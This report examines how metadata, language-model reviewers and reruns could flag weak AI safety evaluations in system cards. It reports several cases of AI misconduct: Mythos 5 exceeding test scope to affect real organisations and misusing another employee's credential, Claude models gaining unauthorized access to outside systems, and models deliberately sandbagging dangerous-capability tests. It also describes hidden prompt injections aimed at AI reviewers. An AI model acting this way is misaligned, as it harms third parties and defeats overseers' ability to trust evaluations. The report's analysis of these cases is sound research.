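In August 2026, AISI published a report on Mythos 5's behavior during a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did then, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations.

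The automated audit in Anthropic's June card ran about 2,900 investigations on Mythos 5, in which another AI model set up scenarios and tried to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5 scored very low on most kinds of concerning behavior that it initiated itself. AISI's test had only 43 runs, so the margin of error around its 21% result is wide, roughly 11% to 35%, but the test revealed something important because it put the model in a different situation. The number of runs would therefore have been a misleading signal of which evaluation deserved scrutiny.

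Close readers of the card would have had some warning. It includes a transcript from the audit in which Mythos 5 found that it was not allowed to use a tool. The model located another employee's credential, called using it "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used it anyway. Anthropic also wrote in the summary that the model sometimes took reckless actions to complete a user's task. A reader could not have learned from either passage how often this would happen in AISI's test.

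Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

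The company then did a much larger triage, starting with an inexpensive scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. This process found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. We can't calculate its sensitivity because nobody has published a check of a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but it shows that simple signals can be useful to people who have the underlying records.

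An even simpler clue was that the same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases. If a developer recorded who built each test environment, then after one incident it would immediately know which other environments to check. An outsider could do the same only if the cards named the partner for each test.

The table sorts the main weaknesses by where a reader could have found them.

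| Weakness | Most useful cheap fact | Where it was visible |
|---|---|---|
| METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 | Test date and model version | Metadata |
| Outsiders could not rerun top benchmark results | Private software or questions | Metadata, but common to most cards |
| OpenAI set no threshold for its o3 biology claim | Blank field | Metadata |
| Anthropic gave little estimate of the effect of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 | No results under alternative conditions | Partly metadata, mostly reading |
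| The summary omitted the sevenfold increase | Tester missing from the summary | Reading |
| METR could not find an upper limit for Mythos 5 | None | Reading METR's summary |
| Fable 5.2 cheated less when told of a test | None | A new test on the public model |
| Mythos 5 went out of bounds in AISI's challenge | None | A new test with safeguards off |
| Test environments were connected to the internet | Who built the environment | Inside access |

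This sorting favors metadata because it starts from a known weakness and looks back for a fact that could have pointed to it, without counting the sound evaluations that the same fact would have flagged. The serious incidents are also at the bottom of the table, where metadata helped outsiders least.

### Two lists of fields to record

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a reporting standard that could supply many of these fields. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, but McCaslin and colleagues expect that it could easily be extended to other risks.

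The checklist contains 28 questions, of which 22 or 23 normally apply to any one test. They fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what danger the test concerns, what result would rule the danger in or out, and an example question.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards in place and the effort made to draw out the model's abilities.
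- **Performance:** typical scores, uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people performed on the same test, or another point of comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would disprove it, predictions, disagreements and the time allowed for considering the results before release.

Some of the standard's criteria are nearly clerical to check, such as the number of questions or runs. Others, such as whether a report describes elicitation "in sufficient detail", require expert judgment. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. A developer may also be justified in omitting details that could help someone build a weapon. In that case, they recommend that the developer show the details to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

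The audit cards proposed by Staufer and colleagues cover who ran the test and who paid for it, which the STREAM checklist leaves out. They also cover the testers' expertise, their access to the model, and the time and computing power they had. Staufer and colleagues drew the fields from a review of 25 earlier papers and also interviewed ten experts.

Their scores for 20 reports suggest that a company's name is a poor guide to disclosure. Four Google documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2. The difference between outside groups and developers was much smaller, with the seven outside reports averaging just under 1 and the 13 developer reports about 0.8. But all seven outside reports scored zero for explaining how the testers were chosen and paid. METR's 2026 notes on payment and editing rights are an improvement.

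Neither project has tested whether better-reported evaluations are more often sound. Their two lists are good sources of candidate signals, but the sensitivity and lift of those signals are unknown.

### How far the comparison with trials holds

Most of the signals from clinical trials have a counterpart in a system card.

| Signal in trials | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Enrollment pace | Testing time and number of runs |
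| Design features | Baseline, model version and effort to draw out abilities |
| Sponsor | Who ran the test, and on what terms |
| Registration | A plan published before testing |

A high number of runs doesn't show that the testing went well, because a computer can repeat a test as often as someone is willing to pay for it. Enrollment in a clinical trial is different because the supply of patients limits it. When people do the testing, the time they have is a better counterpart to enrollment. METR had ten business days, which limited what it could try, although nobody has shown how many days would be enough.

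Design features can mislead in opposite directions in drug trials and AI safety tests. A badly designed drug trial often makes the drug look more effective, as its sponsor wants, but a half-hearted test of dangerous abilities makes the model look less capable, which the developer may prefer. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it. The model version also matters, because developers may keep training a model after outsiders have tested it. Drug trials have no close equivalent, since a tablet doesn't usually change between the trial and the pharmacy.

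Sponsorship can't distinguish one system card from another, and developers control outsiders' access to unreleased models, so the terms of a test are more informative than the tester's name. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the second requires more private information and less reliance on the company's statements. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An audit's level would be easy to record and would distinguish between tests that all count as "third-party".

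Registration is the weakest match. AI developers have no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov where they list each test before running it. STREAM asks whether developers wrote down in advance what would disprove their conclusions, but readers of the finished card have only the company's word for the answer. Without a dated public plan, readers can't tell how many tests a company ran and left out, or whether it repeatedly adjusted the model until the model passed, which would make passing weaker evidence. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

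The difference in sample size is even more serious. Elkin and Zhu had 68,999 trials from thousands of sponsors, while a collection of recent system cards might contain a few dozen from a handful of companies. With 40 fields and 40 cards, a statistical model could fit the existing cards perfectly and be useless for the next one. If one developer's cards happened to be worse, the model might also use quirks of that company's formatting to predict problems.

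### Candid cards have more to flag

A reviewer can criticize only what a developer discloses. Simula knew about the sevenfold increase because Anthropic had published AISI's result, and about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic had described it. In the executive summary of the Claude Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic acknowledged that the model refused malicious requests least often of the models tested as agents, and that it had regressed in conversations about surveillance. If cards lost points for admitted problems, this one would rank below a card whose developer had omitted them.

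Suppose two models have the same ten faults, and one developer reports eight of them while the other reports two. Counting reported faults makes the more candid developer look four times as bad, and if readers punish it for that, it has a reason to publish less next time. Counting blank fields avoids this problem, but a company can fill a field with text that reveals nothing.

A shoddy card is better than no card. If companies face more hostility for publishing a poor card than for publishing nothing, the more open ones will have a reason to become secretive, and outsiders will know less about the most capable models. One remedy is to ask every company the same question. When a developer admits that something went wrong in training, reviewers can ask its competitors whether the same thing happened to them, and treat a refusal to answer as a reason for concern. Reviewers should put companies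 without a card at the top of their list for questions.

When a system card exists, it helps to record each field as "reported, no problem", "reported, problem" or "not reported".

Changes over time may be a fairer signal than comparisons between companies, because a company that used to report something has shown that it was able to. Simula found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about data contamination (test questions in the training data), but had stopped disclosing some details that it used to give. Whether such omissions predict serious flaws is untested.

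### A fair test

Researchers could test how well metadata identifies evaluations that deserve scrutiny by scoring old system cards and then having experts check a random sample. They should score and sample individual evaluations, because one card can contain both excellent and terrible tests. Two assistants would record the metadata for every evaluation in every card from a fixed period. They should use the version of each card published on the first day, so that later corrections don't influence the scores. The researchers would then publish their scoring rule before anyone graded the evaluations.

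Next, they would draw a random sample that included plenty of evaluations with good scores, to avoid the selective labels problem. Two experts would independently judge each evaluation against a written question, such as whether the result supports the claim the developer bases on it. The experts would not see the metadata score or, as far as possible, the developer's name. The name would be hard to hide, because model names, product details and writing style could reveal it.

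Sampling whole cards would not give a useful answer. Suppose that experts graded 40 cards and found ten seriously flawed, and that the metadata score had an AUC of 0.70. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.90, which includes both guessing and an excellent result. With 300 evaluations, of which 60 were flawed, the interval would narrow to about 0.62 to 0.78. But evaluations from the same card resemble one another. If there were 7.5 from each card and their grades had a correlation of 0.3, then:

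Design effect = 1 + (7.5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.95

The 300 evaluations would contain about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval would widen again to roughly 0.56 to 0.84. That would be enough to show that the score was better than chance, but not by how much. If two experts each spent three hours on every evaluation, the grading would take 1,800 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

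The researchers should also leave out one developer at a time, fit the score to the other developers' cards, and test it on the cards left out. If the score works only for developers whose cards were used to fit it, it probably reflects their habits. It would also be worth comparing the score with a trivial measure, such as section length, to see whether the extra fields add anything.

Expert grades would be circular in the same way as risk-of-bias ratings for registered trials. An expert may mark an evaluation down because its card omits the number of runs, and the omission would then seem to predict a low grade that it helped cause. To reduce this, the experts could get the missing details from the developer before grading, or independent testers could rerun some of the evaluations. A few evaluations should also get a full check with inside access, including access to the transcripts and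 the test environment. Otherwise, an evaluation whose test environment was accidentally connected to the internet would count as sound in the reference standard, regardless of its metadata score.

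## When a language model can read the whole report

A language model can now read a long system card for very little money, so nobody has to rank cards by their dates and blank fields to decide which ones to read. But checking an evaluation also involves judging the evidence and rerunning the tests, so the remaining value of metadata depends on how well language models can do those too.

### Models as reviewers of clinical trials

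The best evidence on models' judgment comes from clinical trials, because people have already rated trials for risk of bias. Most of the recent comparisons between model and human ratings use Cochrane's newer tool, RoB 2. A reviewer answers factual questions about a trial, and fixed rules turn the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" for each of five types of bias.

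Researchers usually measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, had ChatGPT-o3 and a panel of human reviewers rate 50 trials, and also collected the ratings from published reviews. Nagao and Kawakita, in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias*, compared three models' ratings of 180 trials with the published ones. The table's first two columns show kappas from the 50 trials, and the last shows the simple percentage of the 180 trials on which ChatGPT-5 matched the published rating.

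| Type of bias | ChatGPT-o3 and panel | Published reviewers and panel | ChatGPT-5 and published reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 0.43 | 0.63 | 76% |
| Departures from the assigned treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 | 69% |
| Missing outcome data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 80% |
| Measurement of outcomes | 0.29 | 0.12 | 76% |
| Selective reporting | 0.37 | 0.22 | 47–51% (all three models) |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.36 | 60–62% |

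ChatGPT-o3 agreed with the panel slightly more than the published reviewers did on missing data, measurement and selective reporting, but with 50 trials these differences could easily be due to chance. Its agreement with the panel on departures from the assigned treatment was close to random.

Nagao and Kawakita think the models did badly on selective reporting because they could not compare the articles with trial registries. The models that Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* had the same problem, failing to retrieve public trial protocols even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. A model that reads only the article can miss an outcome that the investigators left out.

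A model is useful for triage mainly if its flags find the worst trials. The panel rated 11 of the 50 trials as high risk. ChatGPT-o3 flagged 17 trials, including five of the 11, for a precision of 29% and a lift of 1.3. The published reviewers also caught five of the 11 but flagged only six trials, for a lift of 3.8. Nyrhi and colleagues tested four models on another 100 trials, of which about 20 were at high risk according to published reviews. The best two, ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek v3, had a precision of 38% and a lift of about 1.9. Flagging single-center trials in endocrinology gave a lift of 1.6. The comparison is rough because the trials and reviewers were different, but the models that read whole articles did not clearly beat simply flagging single-center trials.

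However, the human ratings are an unreliable standard. *ROBoto2* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.40 between expert raters using RoB 2, and Nyrhi and colleagues put the usual figure for trained reviewers at only 0.15 to 0.20. The models in their study scored between 0.06 and 0.13. Even a perfect judge would often disagree with ratings this inconsistent. Models are also improving: ChatGPT-5 matched the overall rating about 61% of the time, compared with 45% for ChatGPT-4o, and developers have since replaced both.

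*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models followed RoB 2's rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 99% accurate at recognizing which questions applied, but its answers and ratings were consistent from start to finish in only 45% of cases. Most of the inconsistency came from rating bias due to departures from the assigned treatment, where the model's rating followed from its own answers just 58% of the time, compared with 88% to 99% for the other types of bias. Ordinary software can easily fix this by applying the rules to the model's answers, as the spreadsheet that human reviewers use already does. But if the answers are wrong, the software will produce a rating that is consistent with them and also wrong.

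### Scoring AI documentation

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3 in total. It weighted the scores by topic, with the most weight on safety.

| Section | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception |
| Critical risk | 20% | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, child safety |
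| Model details | 15% | Version, architecture |
| Model data | 15% | Training data and how the developer processed it |
| Intended use | 10% | Main uses, uses to avoid |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% | Types of input, length limits |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% | Hardware, energy use |
| Risk mitigations | 4% | Safeguards |

Some of the weights are odd. Red-teaming results count for 1%, the same as the name of the model's developer, while a description of the training data counts for 7%. No item covers who ran a test, how many times they ran it or how uncertain the result is.

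For each item, the software searches the web and collects passages from system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then label the item as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label determines the score. Because the system doesn't read each card from beginning to end, it may mark an item absent when the search missed the right passage.

Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of five frontier models, but they describe the results in words rather than giving a score for each model. They found the most extensive safety evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-5 card and the most detailed reporting on the whole system in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card. xAI's Grok 4.1 card concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks. Google's Gemini 3 card had detailed sections on training data and safety, and Meta's Llama 4 documentation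 emphasized environmental impact and safeguards. The published scores are averages for each developer, with xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta at about 80% and most developers below 60%.

Mamirov and colleagues say they validated the system on many kinds of model, but they report no comparison between its scores and expert judgment. Another ranking from the same month, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also gives reason for caution. It scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and gave Anthropic 60%, Meta 20% and xAI 0% for information about risks. Both rankings could be fair, because the index assessed an older xAI model and used different criteria. But a reader using them to choose which company's documents to question first would reach opposite conclusions about xAI.

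Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* used its own AI agent in a more limited way. Its team gathered information by hand about six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and then used the agent to look for anything they had missed.

Studies that did compare models with people on AI documentation reached very different results. In *MetaGAI* (2026), two doctoral students rated the quality of 100 model cards and data cards (the equivalent for datasets), and their scores correlated at 0.44. Scores from one language model, GPT-OSS-120B, correlated with theirs at only 0.09 and 0.19.

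*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement on a narrower question. Legal experts and language models rated, on a five-point scale, whether 120 excerpts of technical documentation complied with specific articles of the EU's AI Act. Kappas between the models and the median expert, which gave partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.62 to 0.86. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts on all but seven excerpts. But the excerpts described fictional systems, and another language model had written them from instructions specifying how each system should comply or fall short. A real developer is less likely to describe its own violations. Some models were also too lenient. For example, o3 mini gave a higher compliance score than the experts on 54% of excerpts and a lower one on only 2%.

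These results suggest giving language models narrow questions, such as whether a model card reports the number of runs or names the outside testers. Language models are well suited to this kind of metadata collection because developers organize their documents so differently. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different headings in 100 model cards from the website Hugging Face. Language models may therefore do more to improve metadata triage than to replace it, since they can fill in dozens of fields that nobody would have had time to record.

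### Models that rerun the analysis

A language model can also redo a study's analysis. Holtdirk and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and the main claim from each of 180 social science studies and had it write and run its own analysis five times. It produced usable estimates for 169 studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of those, but its effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%.

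Human analysts had also reanalyzed the data for 82 of the studies. The model's conclusion matched the published one in 95% of these, compared with 83% for the humans. This doesn't necessarily make the model a better checker, because it may simply have stayed closer to the paper, as Holtdirk and colleagues warn. Its effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts'. Removing the methods section didn't change how often the model came within 0.05 of the original effect. A checker that leans toward the published answer will miss some of the flaws it is supposed to find.

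*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to check 324 finance papers. Each paper relied on one of 13 natural experiments, such as a rule change that affected some companies but not others. The agents rebuilt the data where necessary and reproduced 42% of the main estimates (128 of 305). They then tried other defensible analyses, such as defining the outcome differently. On average, 25% of these gave a statistically significant result in the published direction.

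Gao and Xiao found that the agents reproduced the main estimate 46 percentage points more often when they could find the authors' data or code. As in SCORE, part of the gap may exist because those files make a result easier to check. The signal would also be nearly useless for triage, because the agents found data or code for only 20 of the 324 papers. Flagging all the others would mean flagging 94% of the sample, so the lift could not exceed 1.07.

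The published t-statistic, which measures an effect relative to its uncertainty, is more promising because every paper with a standard test has one. For claims with a t-statistic 2.7 times as large, the share of alternative analyses that supported the claim was about 20 percentage points higher. That share was also about eight points higher for claims in top journals than for those in journals outside two standard lists of leading titles, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054).

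### Reruns as a reference standard

Metadata signals for AI evaluations have never been tested this way. Agents could make such a test practical by rerunning a random sample of published results, both flagged and unflagged, several times each. This would be very slow for human teams. Gao and Xiao cite an earlier project in which replication teams spent an average of 13 active days on each article, even with the original data and code.

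The agents would make mistakes, and these could make a signal look either worse or better than it is. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 evaluations are flawed and that a signal flags 140 of them, along with 280 of the 800 sound ones. Its true lift is 1.67. If the agents wrongly pass 20% of the flawed evaluations and wrongly fail 20% of the sound ones, regardless of their metadata, they will fail 320 evaluations, of which 168 are flagged:

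Apparent lift = (168 ÷ 420) ÷ (320 ÷ 1,000) = 0.40 ÷ 0.32 = 1.25

Now take a worthless signal, such as a blank settings field that is equally common in flawed and sound evaluations and flags half of each. The agents still wrongly pass 20% of the flawed evaluations. But because they have to guess the missing settings, they wrongly fail 40% of the flagged sound evaluations and only 10% of the unflagged ones. They will fail 360 evaluations, of which 240 are flagged:

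Apparent lift = (240 ÷ 500) ÷ (360 ÷ 1,000) = 0.48 ÷ 0.36 = 1.33

The worthless signal now looks better than the useful one. To correct for this, people would need to check a random sample of the agents' verdicts, including passes and failures for both flagged and unflagged evaluations.

Many reproduction failures would have mundane causes. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes scripts that work only in a certain order, file paths that exist only on the original computer, and figures that appear on screen but are never saved. An agent that fails for one of these reasons has learned almost nothing about whether the finding is correct.

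A successful rerun doesn't show that a finding holds more widely. Testing whether it does requires new data, which for an AI evaluation would mean a new set of questions about the same danger. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 claims from SCORE and found that the agents could design and run analyses effectively but struggled to find new data.

Reruns would also leave out many of the evaluations that matter most. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, only two of 13 companies released the code and prompts that outsiders need to reproduce their tests of a model's abilities. Only IBM released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Agents could test metadata signals on public benchmarks, but a signal that works there might fail on a developer's private test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

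A model that reads only the card also can't check private test questions or transcripts, or detect that a supposedly isolated test environment was connected to the internet. The developer could give a model access to those records, but then outsiders would have to trust the developer's choice of model, instructions and files.

### Text written for an automated reader

People have already tried to influence automated readers by hiding instructions in documents. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) discusses academic manuscripts with hidden text meant to make AI reviewers more favorable, and reports that such manipulation can raise review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. It also mentions job applicants who put white text in their résumés to fool screening software.

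*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found a much smaller effect in an experiment with 1,441 papers. Adding an instruction to be positive raised the average AI rating by about 0.35, to 7.21. The size of the effect probably depends on the model, the wording and the reviewer's own instructions. In tests for the commentary on hidden prompts, the hidden text had no effect when the author explicitly asked the model for criticism.

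Asking for criticism may therefore be a useful defense, but it can make scores worse in other ways. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient, but its scores matched the experts' less well on all three of the study's other measures.

None of this evidence comes from system cards. A large company would be foolish to hide instructions in one, because anyone who copied out the text could find them. It is more likely that a developer would write a detailed paragraph for every topic on an automated scorer's list, starting with the topics that carry the most weight. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies might do this to score well on their system. They expect the requirement for specific detail to make it harder, but a specific, detailed account of a weak test would still earn full marks.

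## How signals lose value once people know them

Most of the people who ran the trials and experiments described so far didn't know that anyone would later rank their work by its blank fields or enrollment dates, but AI developers would know. If readers announce that they check evaluations with missing information first, a developer can avoid a check by supplying the information, even if the evaluation is poor.

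*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant can then pay to change the facts the rule depends on. For example, a school might favor children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents who learn this can buy books that nobody reads. In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant will make a change that turns rejection into acceptance if it costs less than 2.

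For system cards, the reader is Jury, the developer is Contestant, and acceptance means that the reader does not scrutinize the evaluation. A developer changes a signal whenever doing so is less burdensome than the scrutiny it avoids.

In the earlier example of 200 evaluations, the signal flagged 77, including 14 of the 20 flawed ones. Suppose the signal is a blank field, and the developers of seven of those 14 flawed evaluations fill it in but change nothing else. The signal now flags 70 evaluations, seven of them flawed. Precision falls from 18% to the base rate of 10%, so the lift is 1. If an eighth developer does the same, a flagged evaluation is less likely to be flawed than one picked at random from all 200.

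The damage to the signal depends on which developers fill in the field. If the developers of 32 of the 63 sound evaluations do it too, seven of the remaining 38 flags are right and precision is back at 18%, although the signal now finds only seven flawed evaluations. But developers with something to hide have a stronger motive to fill in the field, because a check would take up some time for the developer of a sound evaluation but could damage the reputation of the developer of a flawed one.

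### Late and edited entries in trial registries

Medical journals gave investigators a similar motive in 2005, when they began to require registration before the first patient joined. Registering takes little work, and investigators can do it after the trial has started. Only 37% of the registrations in Lindsley's Cochrane sample were on time, but someone who checks only for a registration number would treat the rest as equally good. Asking the authors doesn't help much. Most of those who answered The BMJ's question about late-registered trials gave the wrong answer, though some may have been confused about the rules.

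The registration date is harder to fake because the registry records it, but an investigator who registers on time can still switch outcomes later. Suppose a drug does nothing, and the investigators register one main outcome but measure ten unrelated ones. Each has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The investigators can then present the lucky outcome as the main one, in the paper and in an edited registry entry, while the registration date still looks fine.

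Investigators can also edit the target enrollment. In the German data from Yerunkar and colleagues, the median terminated trial planned for 80 patients and enrolled 23. If investigators lowered that target to 25 before stopping the trial, its current entry would show enrollment at 92% of the target.

Both kinds of edit can be legitimate, for example when new evidence makes the original outcome pointless. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of each entry, so a reader can compare the published paper with the plan as it stood when the first patient joined. This check is much harder to game than one based on the current entry, but it takes longer than copying a number.

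### Choosing the best of 27 versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accuses AI developers of a similar kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the operators estimate a score for each model from the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues analyzed about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions, while the public saw a score only for the version the company chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

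Picking the best of several scores exaggerates quality even if the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, choosing the higher of two identical entries would add about 6 points on average, and choosing the highest of 27 would add about 22.

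LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could use it, and that larger companies test more versions because they build more. It also said that the paper's simulation, which suggested gains of 100 points or more, used an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimated that a company testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

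The operators are probably right about the simulation. The paper inconsistently gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. But the operators also object that the two scores for the identical entries were within the margin of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks its highest score is exploiting that margin.

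New votes remove only the part of the advantage that comes from luck, leaving the part that comes from real differences between versions. LMArena considers that remaining part a benefit, since the site is helping companies find their best models. Whether it is depends on whether Arena voters want the same things as other users. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model. With the most Arena data, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard, but it does show that a model can get much better at one kind of test without improving much in general.

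Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several members of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena's reputation depends on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and limit each company to testing perhaps three versions at a time. LMArena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes would help correct for lucky scores, but readers still wouldn't see the scores of the rejected versions. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply didn't address this point, which he found the most interesting in the paper.

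A developer could do the same with a safety test by trying several versions of a model, or several question formats, and reporting the most flattering result. The system card could still have every field filled in. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, explains that small changes in prompts and formatting can alter results considerably, and that poor documentation lets developers pick the results they like. Adding a field for the number of versions and formats tried would help, but only if developers filled it in honestly.

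In tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is the flattering result. Eriksson and colleagues call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and say a developer might arrange it to avoid regulation. They describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on these tests, and the models did so while keeping their scores on harmless tests. The researchers also trained models to hit particular scores. The test date, sample size and number of runs would show no sign of sandbagging.

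### Training compute as a legal filter

Legislators already use one metadata signal, training compute, to decide which models need closer oversight. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, although the developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

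According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's law relies on companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and lets government bodies verify what the companies say. If the law's threshold misses a dangerous model, those bodies may have no disclosures to verify.

A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may now miss many of the most capable models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the state of the art. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and argues that compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).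 In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. Another participant, Vladimir_Nesov, points out that "most" leaves room for the Mythos and Fable models to have used more.

This signal looks stale rather than gamed, meaning that its relationship with the thing it indicates has changed for reasons unrelated to the rule. Vladimir_Nesov's guesses show how this could happen. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods have since made training three times as efficient, a developer could now build an equally capable model with 10²⁶ operations. That model would be down at the law's threshold without anyone having tried to avoid the law.

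A company trying to avoid the law would be more likely to stop just short of the threshold, since extra compute is useful. Kaplan wrote that many of the models used "considerably less", which fits the innocent explanation better. This isn't proof, because Anthropic has not published the compute used for each model. With those figures, regulators could look for an unusual number of models just under 10²⁶ and check whether the same pattern appeared among developers the law didn't cover.

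Regulators can fix a stale threshold by setting a new number based on recent models, but developers who deliberately stay below the line will adjust to the new number too. Even a well-meant update has drawbacks. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, thinks a proposed federal cutoff of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers and give richer ones an edge. He said leading models use about 100 times as much compute as the cutoff, but Kaplan's statement implies that most of the 2026 Claude models use less than ten times as much.

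### A substitute that would be easy to game

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure. He proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts:

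Loss = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Better algorithms reduce the loss, so this measure would capture some of the progress that a compute threshold misses.

However, a company could easily make the loss look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a company could be subtler. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 and the agreed limit is 2.10, so the model has gone too far. The company alters it to give one word in every thousand a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, for which −ln(*p*) is about 230:

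0.999 × 2.00 + 0.001 × 230 = 2.23

The model now appears to be within the limit and has lost almost no ability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports Kaplan's view that evading such a limit would cost almost nothing.

Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors could catch many such tricks by reading the training code and data and giving the model a little extra training to bring out hidden abilities. But it may be unclear what counts as a trick. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several words at once, which would make its loss hard to compare with other models'.

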